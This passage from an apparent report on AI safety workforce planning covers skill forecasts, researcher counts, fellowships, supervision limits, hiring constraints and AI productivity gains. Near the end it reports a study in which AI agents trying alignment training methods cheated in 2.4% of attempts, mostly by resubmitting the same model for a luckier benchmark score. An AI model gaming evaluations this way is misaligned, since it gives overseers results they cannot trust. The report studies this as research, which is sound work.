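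The list covers scarce skills, but an organisation may not need many people with a scarce skill. A think tank might take a year to find its only Mandarin speaker and a month to find eight engineers. That difference should affect when the think tank starts recruiting, but not how many people it plans for. The published results also give no count for each answer, so readers can't tell whether 4 or 30 of the 38 people named a particular profile.

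In the last quarter of 2025, MATS carried out 23 new interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still wanted to hire Iterators most, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the work of running experiments day to day. Over the next two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with "research taste", meaning the judgement to pick promising questions and plan projects of a sensible size without constant guidance.

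The MATS report gives the clearest published forecast of skills in the field, but the evidence behind it is thin. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions from interviews and does not say how many interviewees gave each answer. The 23 interviewees included funders, think tanks and government bodies. If 14 of them worked at technical organisations, which is a guess, "most" of that group could mean eight people. These people work in the same small field, talk to each other and read the same predictions about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent judgements would be. The whole forecast also depends on how quickly AI tools improve.

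80,000 Hours and MATS seem to disagree about how much experience employers want. Several people told 80,000 Hours that talent, or one to three years of building a relevant skill, could be enough for a job if the candidate also took a short course or fellowship on AI. MATS found that employers wanted experienced researchers who need almost no supervision, because these employers have too few senior people to train anybody. The difference is probably mostly due to the jobs covered, since 80,000 Hours excludes technical AI research from its advice and MATS interviewed mainly technical organisations. The audience may also matter, because 80,000 Hours wrote for a newsletter that encourages people to apply.

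Employers outside AI safety also struggle to find experienced staff. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025) found that 35% of organisations in the UK struggled to fill AI jobs, and that senior posts were particularly hard to fill. Lack of work experience was about as common a barrier (31%) as lack of technical skills (30%). A profile that asks for "three machine learning researchers" therefore leaves out how much experience they need. Recruiting three recent graduates is very different from recruiting three people who have each led a team, and the two groups can do different work.

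### Checking the forecasts

When MATS published its second report, a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up. John Teichman, who had done the new interviews, replied that MATS hadn't "expressly" assessed this. His impression was that the three types were still useful but the emphasis was shifting, and that the predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change". He suggested checking again in two years.

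There was little in the 2024 report to check. yams and colleagues had written that their ranking held only at that moment, and that interviewees' predictions of future needs didn't point in the same direction. Somebody could still test whether the ranking described later hiring as well. The 2025 report makes predictions with rough dates, which are easier to test:

| Expected in late 2025 | When to check | What to compare |
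|---|---|---|
| Connectors become more valuable | End of 2027 | Hires who set their own research direction, their pay relative to Iterators, and new organisations built around a new idea |
| Fewer junior technical jobs | 2027 to 2030 | Junior posts as a share of all technical posts |
| More demand for Amplifiers | Every year | Research and programme managers as a share of staff, and the months it takes to hire one |

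The check should use shares as well as totals. If the whole field doubles, the number of junior technical posts could rise even if employers want relatively fewer of them. The check should also test whether the forecast is more accurate than simply assuming that next year's mix will be the same as this year's, because otherwise the interviews aren't worth the time they take.

Small samples are another difficulty. If 5 of 50 research adverts in 2025 asked for somebody to set a new research direction and 9 of 50 did in 2027, the rise from 10% to 18% would seem to support the forecast, but random variation alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. With 500 adverts in each year, the same percentages would be strong evidence. Few people collect that many comparable adverts, and the existing tags don't record whether a job is for a Connector. Somebody would have to define "Connector"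 now and sort the adverts from both years by that definition. MATS's description has already changed a little. In 2024 it described Connectors as people who link theory with experiments, and in 2025 as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is much rarer.

Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. The 2024 findings led MATS to favour Iterators when choosing whom to train. If Iterators are easy to hire in 2027, employers may never have needed as many as they claimed, or MATS and others may have trained enough of them. Telling which would require figures on both vacancies and applicants.

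The demand for Amplifiers has more later support than any other finding, though the support isn't independent. About 18 months after the first report, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that training Amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" for anybody trying to build up the field. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* also describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, based on a conversation with Kidd, who had managed and edited the 2024 report, and adds that other leaders say similar things. Its 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker outside this circle, in which organisations had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts.

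### Generalists and specialists

When future projects are not yet defined, the obvious choice is to hire generalists, which here means people who can do several kinds of work fairly well. In AI safety the word often refers to people in operations or management. Generalists are less likely to be left without useful work when plans change, and they can fill gaps in more than one team.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose a biologist does a full year's useful work on a biology project but only 20% as much on any other project, while a generalist does 70% as much on any project. The biologist is the better hire only if the chance that the work will be biology is above about 63%. Few organisations can be that sure of next year's work, so most should hire mainly generalists.

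The calculation changes if the generalist produces nothing on a biology project and still manages 70% on the others. The biologist is then the better hire whenever the chance of biology work is above one in three. An institute with five projects, each with an independent 15% chance of needing a biologist full-time, has a 56% chance that at least one of them will. It should hire a biologist, even though any particular project is unlikely to need one. The chance that two or more projects will need one is only 16%, so a second biologist isn't worth hiring in advance.

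For each skill, it is useful to know whether a capable person could learn it between finding out about the project and having to do the work. Six months is roughly enough for many kinds of machine learning experiment, but there is usually not enough time to learn the skills needed for security, biology or government.

Security is the clearest case in the hiring data, where AI companies asked for it more often than for research or software engineering. Only 129 of the 314 postings that asked for security also asked for software engineering, so most of the jobs were not for programmers who know a little security. An engineer who learns security on the job may also leave a vulnerability that nobody notices until someone has used it to steal a model.

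In biology, a generalist could write software that asks a model a thousand questions about growing a virus. But a generalist can't judge from a textbook whether the answers would work in a laboratory, or whether they would help somebody past a step where beginners normally fail. A wrong judgement could lead ministers to ignore a dangerous model or panic about a harmless one.

Knowledge of government is harder to test for, and technical people probably underestimate it more often. MATS found that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials actually make policy. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and people pick it up by working in or near government. It includes knowing when a proposal has a chance, who has to agree to it, and when to accept a compromise. Respondents told 80,000 Hours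 that one to three years of policy experience is plenty for making an impact, but that is too long for a project that starts next month.

Putting safety techniques into products is another job that is hard to train for outside AI companies. MATS distinguishes research jobs, which explore new safety techniques, from implementation jobs, which build those techniques into a product without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Implementation takes senior engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and the companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineers. A company that counts only its safety researchers will therefore miss the engineers it has to borrow from another department.

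Contractors and secondees can do some of the rarely needed specialist work. A stronger objection to employing specialists is that managers tend to hire them for whichever risk is in the news, and the news can change before the specialists finish their first project.

A sensible team for an undefined programme probably consists mostly of adaptable engineers and researchers, with one or two specialists in each essential field. It helps if the specialists have a second skill. Research with policy was the most common pair of skills in the job postings (11%), followed by research with software engineering (10%). One MATS author also argued for a mixture, claiming that five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators. Nobody has measured this and it could easily be an exaggeration, but most people who have worked in a team of very similar colleagues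 will see why he believes it.

### Operations and research management

People planning research organisations tend to start with the research and use a ratio to add other staff at the end. Under IFP's support ratios, 20 technical people need two or three support staff, but the ratio doesn't determine whether those should be an accountant, a recruiter, an events organiser or someone to run the director's office.

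Job adverts reflect some of this confusion. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. Five of the interviewees described jobs that organisations had created by combining their unresolved needs in one listing. A planner who writes "operations: 1" in the profile should expect the same result. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, yet interviewees also described positions that stayed empty for months. This may be partly because employers and applicants use different names for the same work. The field has no public list of job types and the skills each one needs, which also makes it hard to add up several organisations' forecasts.

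According to 80,000 Hours, a chief operating officer turns leaders' decisions into working systems for hiring, pay and management, while a chief of staff takes on part of an executive's work, such as a hiring round or public communications. A recruiting lead looks for candidates before there is a vacancy and designs the tests used to assess them. A programme manager runs events, fellowships or publications from proposal to final invoice. One person can do parts of all four jobs in an organisation of ten people, but would struggle to in one of 50.

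How many of them an organisation needs depends more on how fast it is growing than on its size. 80,000 Hours knows of a non-profit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. If each hire takes 100 hours of staff time, as assumed earlier for a government centre, 40 hires would occupy about two and a half people full-time for the year. A non-profit of 80 that isn't growing would need far less recruiting, but the same support ratio would give both organisations the same number of support staff.

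Research managers are easy to leave out of the profile because they are neither researchers nor support staff. They plan projects with the researchers, set goals, review drafts and deal with problems before they stop the work. MATS employs research managers to support its trainees and describes them as Amplifiers. They don't have to be excellent researchers, and 80,000 Hours thinks that people who have been project managers, people managers or executive coaches can do the job very well. Many people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it, so an organisation may wait a long time for one of its researchers to volunteer. The shortage of supervisors also limits how fast a team can grow, so leaving out these posts can make the rest of the plan impossible.

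Of the 349 job postings with leadership titles such as chief, head, director or founder, 52% required management skills, 36% operations and only 9% research. Some of the postings not tagged as research probably needed a good understanding of it that the tags don't record. Even so, a plan that relies on senior researchers growing into all the leadership posts seems to train them for different jobs from the ones employers advertise.

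Senior managers who also understand AI safety are so scarce that many organisations have given up looking for them. 80,000 Hours reports that many train and promote their own junior staff instead. One expert it interviewed would accept several years less management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. Because people need time to learn to do this, an organisation that expects to need a head of operations in two years should have a junior operations post in this year's profile, even if the current director can manage without one.

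## Limits on recruiting and supervising new staff

A manager can have a sound estimate of how many people the work needs and a sensible mix of skills, and still be unable to hire them. Some of the people needed haven't yet acquired the skills, and others aren't eligible for the job. New staff also need supervision, which the hiring managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 described as the main shortage.

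### How many researchers there are

One forecast of the supply of safety researchers has since been compared with a later count, which is rare in this field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) listed about 20 organisations and estimated how many people worked full-time on technical safety at each, using staff web pages, LinkedIn, lists of publications and information from people who worked there. Adding 80 people from elsewhere, such as independent researchers, brought the total to 277. The published range of 99 to 558 is probably too wide, because its lower end is the sum of all the low guesses and its upper end is the sum of all the high ones.

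McAleese then assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero at its founding, and fitted a curve to the yearly totals. The curve rose by about 28% a year, giving 484 researchers in 2025 and 1,000 by 2028. McAleese counted again in 2025 and found 620 FTE at 68 active organisations, so the forecast was 22% below the actual count. Another version of the count has 604, which makes the error 20%.

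Most of the error came from the starting point. The fitted curve put the field at about 200 people in 2022, below McAleese's own count of 277. Growth of 28% a year from 277 gives 581 in 2025, within 7% of the later count. This match overstates the accuracy of the growth rate, because part of the apparent growth came from better counting. The list of organisations more than tripled between the two counts, and some of the additions already existed in 2022.

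The new curve that came with the 2025 count grows by 21% a year. It assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This makes past numbers look too large and growth too slow. Comparing the earlier direct count of 277 with the 2025 count of 620 gives growth of 31% a year, which is probably too fast. Starting from 620, the field would have about 910 technical researchers in 2027 if it grew by 21% a year, and about 1,060 if it grew by 31%.

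The level is more doubtful than the growth rate. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites and made what he called an intuitive guess for each. Readers objected to several of the guesses, and other published figures differ too:

| Team | McAleese's 2025 count (technical FTE) | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | 50 | Over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT in 2026 |
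| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | About 18, according to one of its staff |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Over 40, according to a reader |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200, in a newspaper columnist's rough count |

AISI may have hired some of its technical staff after McAleese counted them. The OpenAI figures probably measure different things. McAleese counted only teams that do technical safety research full-time. Olson (2026), in the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many people at the leading AI companies focus on safety, and concluded that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat, in a short summary of the column titled *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as 373 of more than 11,000 staff at four companies, and complains that nobody defined what the 373 had in common.

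A more basic objection is that McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, but many people work on it elsewhere, especially in universities. One university researcher who raised this also noted that many Chinese groups were missing. Conference papers support the objection. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified papers at leading machine learning and ethics conferences, found 580 on AI safety in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Staff at the organisations on McAleese's list can't have more than doubled in a year. Some may have written more papers, and some authors may have started to describe the kind of work they already did as safety research, but many of the new papers must have come from people he didn't count.

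A planner can use the count to judge whether a hiring plan is plausible. At 21% annual growth, the field gains about 130 technical people in the year after the 2025 count. AISI's extra £120M, if it arrives over three years, could pay for about that many new staff, and the larger version of CAISI that IFP costed would need about 150 people in its workstreams. Both bodies could hire from outside the field, and not all their posts are technical. But if both recruit quickly from the existing field, they will take a large share of its new researchers.

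### Plenty of juniors

Fellowships, in which newcomers spend a few months doing research with an experienced mentor, appear to solve this problem. The April 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, roughly twice the 1,100 people, technical and non-technical, in McAleese's 2025 count of the whole field. It also estimated that a few hundred more finish governance fellowships each year.

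The same review found too few senior researchers who could mentor juniors and too few experienced heads of operations. Grantmakers are even scarcer, with only 30 to 60 worldwide.

The share of fellows who go on to work in AI safety is uncertain. MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 participants did. The other main source, Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and also found about 80%. Clay made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement about which jobs counted, and warned readers to treat it as a rough indication.

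The profiles also cover only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field have less reason to mention it. If none of the missing alumni worked in AI safety, the true share of alumni in the field would be between 27% and 40%, and if all of them did, it would be above 90%. The 2024 MATS survey has the same weakness. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 46% of alumni replied and that 78% of those were working on alignment, some independently or as interns, which shows only that at least 36% of all alumni were.

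Later surveys have not settled the question. According to an unsigned analysis of a 2025 alumni survey, published with an evaluation of how MATS (2026) selects its fellows, successful alumni were more likely to reply. In its table, 83% to 100% of respondents from each cohort were at AI safety organisations, but its summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more.

Employers' records are more reliable, because an employer knows whom it hired. Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows in its programme joined the company full-time to work on AI safety, and that others took safety jobs elsewhere. This is a single, well-funded programme run by a company that hires from it, so a small remote fellowship should expect a lower rate.

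Probably fewer than 80% of fellows across all the fellowships find safety jobs. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found them in 2026, 1,600 people would join a field of about 1,100 in one year. The field count is too low and some people finish two fellowships (11% of Clay's sample did another one afterwards), but these corrections would have to be very large to make 80% plausible. Many fellows probably end up doing something else.

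For an employer with eight junior posts, it makes little difference whether 20% or 80% of the 2,000 fellows each year look for work in the field, since even 20% would mean 400 people. The fellowships do affect the supply of supervisors, though, because they use the same senior researchers who supervise junior staff. MATS (2026) lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, each with about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. If every programme used that ratio, 2,000 fellows would need nearly 1,700 mentor places a year. Mentors can take part more than once, and other programmes may give each of them more fellows, but the time senior researchers spend on fellows still leaves them less time for junior colleagues.

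### A model of supervision

The supervision ratio is the number of juniors one senior researcher can supervise well. A model in which all the numbers are assumptions illustrates how strongly this ratio limits growth.

An institute has ten senior researchers who each supervise three juniors. Each year a tenth of the staff at each level leave, and a fifth of the remaining juniors become seniors. After a year, 9 of the original seniors and 27 of the juniors remain. On average, 5.4 of those juniors have become seniors, so the institute has 14.4 seniors.

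If each senior can supervise only 1.5 juniors, the institute starts with 15 juniors. After a year 13.5 remain and 2.7 of them become seniors, so there are 11.7 seniors. The general formula is

seniors next year = seniors now × (0.9 + 0.18 × juniors per senior)

where 0.9 is the share of seniors who stay and 0.18 is the share of juniors who stay and become seniors (0.9 × 0.2). If the institute recruits enough juniors each year to keep the ratio constant, the difference grows quickly:

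| Years from now | Seniors, with 3 juniors each | All staff | Seniors, with 1.5 juniors each | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 58 | 11.7 | 29 |
| 3 | 29.9 | 119 | 16.0 | 40 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 248 | 21.9 | 55 |

The first institute grows to 149 people, the number in IFP's workstreams, in under four years. The second takes more than eleven years, however much money it has, unless it hires seniors from outside. If a minister told the first institute to double its staff from 40 to 80 within a year, it would end the year with 14.4 seniors and 65.6 juniors, or 4.6 juniors for each senior. The load on each senior would be heavier earlier in the year, because the new seniors would still be juniors for much of it.

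Hiring one senior lets the institute take on three more juniors, so one unfilled senior post can delay four hires. But the institute usually hires that senior from another safety organisation, which can then take on fewer juniors. Only training supervisors, or recruiting them from other fields, increases the total number in AI safety.

The model's results depend on who leaves. If AI companies hire away a fifth of the seniors each year instead of a tenth, and juniors leave at the same rate as before, the number of seniors grows by 34% with three juniors per senior and by 7% with 1.5. Senior pay can therefore affect the team's size in five years more than the number of junior posts this year does.

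A manager can't get around the limit by giving each senior more juniors. Suppose each senior supervises six juniors instead of three, and worse supervision halves the share who become seniors, from a fifth to a tenth. The number of seniors still grows by 44% a year, but the institute pays twice as many juniors. The seniors also do less research. If each junior takes half a day a week, three juniors use 30% of a senior's time and six use 60%.

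This model assumes that researchers become senior in a single step, but in practice a researcher might supervise one intern after a year and a whole team after six years. The assumption that a fifth of juniors become seniors each year, which implies about five years of training, is a guess. The MATS figure of 1.2 fellows for each mentor doesn't help much in estimating how many juniors a senior can supervise, since mentors have other jobs and may already supervise staff there. An institute can collect better numbers by asking its juniors how often they were stuck for a week waiting for advice, and by recording when each first ran a project alone.

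### What older work on growth adds

The economist Edith Penrose made a similar argument about companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A company's existing managers have to plan any expansion and bring new managers into the team. New managers can't contribute fully until they have worked with the others for a while, and the company can't buy that experience. In Penrose's account, managers' capacity therefore limits how fast a company can grow at any time, but not how large it can eventually become. As newcomers learn the job and new work becomes routine, the managers have time to plan further expansion.

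Much of this applies to a safety institute, where only people who know its tests, software and dealings with AI companies can teach them to newcomers, and the same people choose whom to hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives two examples from grantmaking. Longview Philanthropy grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, tripled in the same time. The review suggests that growing faster would lower the quality of their work, but presents this as a guess because neither foundation has said so.

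The comparison with companies is weaker in two respects. In Penrose's account, managers get time back when new work becomes routine, but open research may never become routine, so a senior researcher may be just as busy with the same three juniors two years later. Companies can also gain managers by buying another company, which a government institute can't normally do. The nearest equivalent is a grant to a university group that already has its own supervisors.

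Contracts with consulting firms might work in a similar way. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) argues that funders could expand safety work quickly if they could direct even a fraction of the IT consulting industry's staff towards it. To check whether enough of them have the skills, the study used LinkedIn CVs to estimate how many machine learning researchers the firms employ, and ran a work trial lasting several days. The firms also supply managers who know how to run a software project, but few of these managers are likely to know which safety questions are worth studying, so the institute's senior staff would still have to set the questions and judge the answers.

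Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He was concerned with delays over weeks and months, whereas Penrose was concerned with years. In one of his examples, three people have two months to do nine person-months of work, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the first month training them while the other two do two person-months of work, which leaves seven for five people to finish in the last month. The project is still late, even before counting the time it takes to divide the work up again. Larger teams also spend more time coordinating, because 5 people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other and 10 people form 45.

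An engineer hired partway through a model's pre-release testing may be trained too late to help. Suppose a company gives an institute a model to test six weeks before launch, and the team is behind after three weeks. A new engineer who needs three weeks to learn the test software will be ready on launch day, and a colleague will have lost time teaching them. The institute would do better to drop the least important test or borrow someone who already knows the software.

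Brooks called his rule an oversimplification, and it doesn't apply to all safety work. He accepted that extra people help when a job divides into parts that need no communication, for example when ten people each check the transcripts from a different test. The rule also matters less when the deadline is far away, because a month of training is under 3% of a new person's time on a three-year project. It is mainly a reason to hire before the work becomes urgent, not an argument against hiring for a research programme that will last for years.

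### Hiring time

The model also assumed that juniors arrive as soon as there is room for them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* includes a senior professional's account of applying for a job managing a small team. The process had eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. This is one person's account and probably an extreme one, but other interviewees described processes that lasted several months, and some organisations openly preferred an empty post to the risk of hiring the wrong person. Those organisations may not be accounting for the work left undone while the post is empty.

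Long hiring processes also take time from people who already have little to spare. The organisation that received 670 applications for a single post would need about 56 hours to spend five minutes on each. If only its senior researchers can judge the applications, this would take one of them about a week and a half, before anyone has marked a test.

More hiring stages don't necessarily produce better hires. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance. An interviewee from the technology industry said the most effective employers immediately made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. That works when many applicants are good enough, as seems true for junior research posts. It is riskier for a head of operations, whose mistakes affect everybody, although leaving that post empty also does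 a lot of harm.

A planner should count backwards from the date when the work starts. If an institute needs someone in post on 1 April 2027, its hiring process takes eight months and the candidate has to give three months' notice, it has to advertise by the beginning of May 2026. The Treasury announced AISI's extra money in October 2026, after that deadline. With a three-month process and one month's notice, the institute could have advertised as late as the beginning of December.

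### Clearance, nationality and pay

Government institutes also face limits that a better process can't remove. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, says that lengthy security clearance can prevent experts without a long history of living in the UK from sharing what they know in classified settings. These experts may be able to work at the institute but not to brief the officials who most need their knowledge.

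Clearance also limits supervision. Suppose only three of an institute's ten seniors can see classified material. They can supervise nine juniors on classified projects, and those juniors need clearance too. The other seven seniors can't take over if one of the three leaves, so the institute has to plan staffing for classified and unclassified work separately. It can reduce the problem by keeping the classified parts of the work as small as possible, for example by having uncleared staff build the test software and cleared staff run the few tests that use secret information.

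Wallich also mentions rigid promotion rules and two hiring practices that can hide a good specialist: removing names from applications and using standard interview panels. Both practices are meant to make hiring fairer, and dropping them could undo that.

Nationality and residence rules, government pay and vetting delays together exclude more candidates than any one of them does alone. Suppose 100 people could do a particular job. If half meet the residence rule, 60% of those would accept government pay, and half of the remainder would wait for vetting to finish, 15 candidates are left. These percentages are invented, and the factors may be related, since someone who has lived in the country for years may also be more willing to wait. But a planner who counts 100 possible candidates and expects to hire ten will probably hire fewer.

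In the United States, pay is a larger obstacle than procedure. Until 2028, agencies can use "direct-hire authority" to skip most of the usual steps for technical AI jobs, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood consider it harder to attract suitable candidates than to select them. Bonuses can raise pay above the $195,200 that IFP assumed, but only to $250,600, while the brief puts median pay for software engineers in the industry at over $500,000. The comparison is a little unfair because the industry figure comes from a page about pay at Anthropic, and many engineers elsewhere earn much less. New officials may also have to sell their shares in private technology companies, which can cost a senior researcher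 more than the difference in salary.

Lower pay doesn't stop people from applying. The US Tech Force, a federal programme for 1,000 technologists on terms of one to two years, received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But short terms make it harder to develop senior staff. In the supervision model, if all 30 juniors were on two-year terms and half left each year, 15 would remain after a year and 3 would become seniors. The institute would then have 12 seniors instead of 14.4, and it would keep the new ones only if it had permanent posts for them. Salvador and colleagues also propose a reserve of people who work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private-sector jobs. Each of these part-time experts could supervise one or two juniors, provided the work has nothing to do with the expert's main employer.

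## How AI tools change the number of people needed

Every staffing method relies on an assumption about how much one person gets done in a year. A bottom-up estimate includes it in the person-years for each package. A budget-based estimate leaves it out, but a director still needs it to know what the 33 people the budget covers will finish. AI systems that write code and run experiments are changing how much one person gets done, quickly for some kinds of work and hardly at all for others.

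### Hours saved and tasks added

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a task takes a researcher 100 hours. AI tools then do the work that filled 80 of those hours, and checking their output takes a tenth as long, or 8 hours. The researcher now spends 20 + 8 = 28 hours on the task.

If AI tools cut the time for each task from 100 hours to 28, the institute needs 72% fewer people to do the same tasks as before. But some experiments that weren't worth 100 hours of a researcher's time may be worth 28. If four times as many tasks are now worth doing, they take 4 × 28 = 112 hours for every 100 the institute used to spend, so it needs 12% more people. Staff numbers stay the same if there are about 3.6 times as many tasks.

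Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Hours automated, out of 100 | Checking time as a share of those hours | Human hours left | Tasks at which staff numbers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 28 | 3.6 times as many |
| 80 | 50% | 60 | 1.7 times as many |
| 80 | 100% | 100 | No change |
| 50 | 10% | 55 | 1.8 times as many |
| 95 | 10% | 14.5 | 6.9 times as many |

If checking takes as long as doing the work, the tools save no time. Even if checking took no time, the 20 hours of work that the tools can't do would remain, so the team could do at most five times as many tasks. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

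The total also doesn't show the change in who does the work. Suppose a junior used to do the 80 hours and a senior the other 20, and only the senior can do the checking. Each task now takes 28 senior hours instead of 20, and no junior hours. With four times as many tasks, the institute needs 5.6 times as much senior time, although its total hours rise by only 12%.

### Measured gains in coding

The best evidence on how much time AI tools save comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for pull requests per engineer to double within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

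The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise had other causes, so the study measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose use stayed the same. The study's preferred estimate is that AI use had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. At that rate, about seven engineers could do the work of ten, compared with about five if the whole rise were attributed to AI.

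Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and doubled after about nine months of use. An institute that tried the tools for a month and based next year's staffing on the result would probably plan for too many engineers. The gain was smaller in older code (about 12%, which could be due to chance) than in code started since 2022 (44%).

These numbers are less certain than they look because developers chose when to start using AI, and the most enthusiastic may have changed how they worked at the same time. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, but neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But they regard their own results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company paid for unlimited AI use and much of its code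 was new.

### From code to research

Anthropic's published estimates of its own productivity gains from AI are smaller for measures closer to research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with the newest model as with no AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast.

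Writing code is only one part of a research project. Suppose it takes 40% of the time (an invented figure) and AI tools make it eight times faster. The project then takes 60% + 5% = 65% of the time it used to, so the team works about 1.5 times as fast. A planner who divided the number of staff by eight would have only about a fifth of the people needed.

Counts of code produced also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a type of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the estimate doesn't mean that it saved four person-years.

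Staff surveys avoid some of these problems but have others. An Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the report and judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

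Two newer company measurements cover tasks instead of code, but neither gives staff numbers. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close direction, and Anthropic found no area in which it works without human involvement. The 26% can't be converted into a number of posts because the index doesn't measure hours, and supervising a task may take ten minutes or a whole day.

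OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, gives a better idea of how much supervision such work needs. Over the previous six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an unclear outcome. Its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. This is not equivalent to three extra colleagues, because some agent time goes on failed attempts and most of it needs somebody to set the task and use the result.

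The same publication has one piece of evidence about actual jobs. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped the sessions to improve its systems instead. The company attributes this to coding agents that are good at fixing such problems. The team kept its staff, but an institute planning a post to provide this kind of help might decide it doesn't need one.

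### Automated alignment research

The study closest to a safety institute's own work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), appeared in August and tested whether AI agents could find ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or complying with disguised harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic or had taken part in its fellowship, while Wen is listed at the University of California, Berkeley. The agents also ran on Anthropic's model, so this is close to a company's own result.

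Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on one graphics processor for about 30 minutes, received a score on several public benchmarks and tried again. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours, and the study's team then carried out their ideas.

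The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's idea, though the agents' figure excludes the cost of graphics processors.

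The study acknowledges that its comparison favours the agents. The researchers had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is more likely to reflect luck. A researcher who could run experiments for a week would probably have done better. The participants may also not have been the strongest in the field. The more useful finding for staffing is that giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results, so senior researchers may not need to spend much time suggesting methods for problems like these.

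People still had to define the problems. They chose the ten behaviours, selected and validated the benchmarks, and wrote the rules against cheating. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so each problem needed several benchmarks. Monitoring software detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. An institute that wanted to use agents this way would need fewer people to try training methods and more to build good tests, and it would have to rebuild the tests as models improved.

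### Checking, choosing and computing

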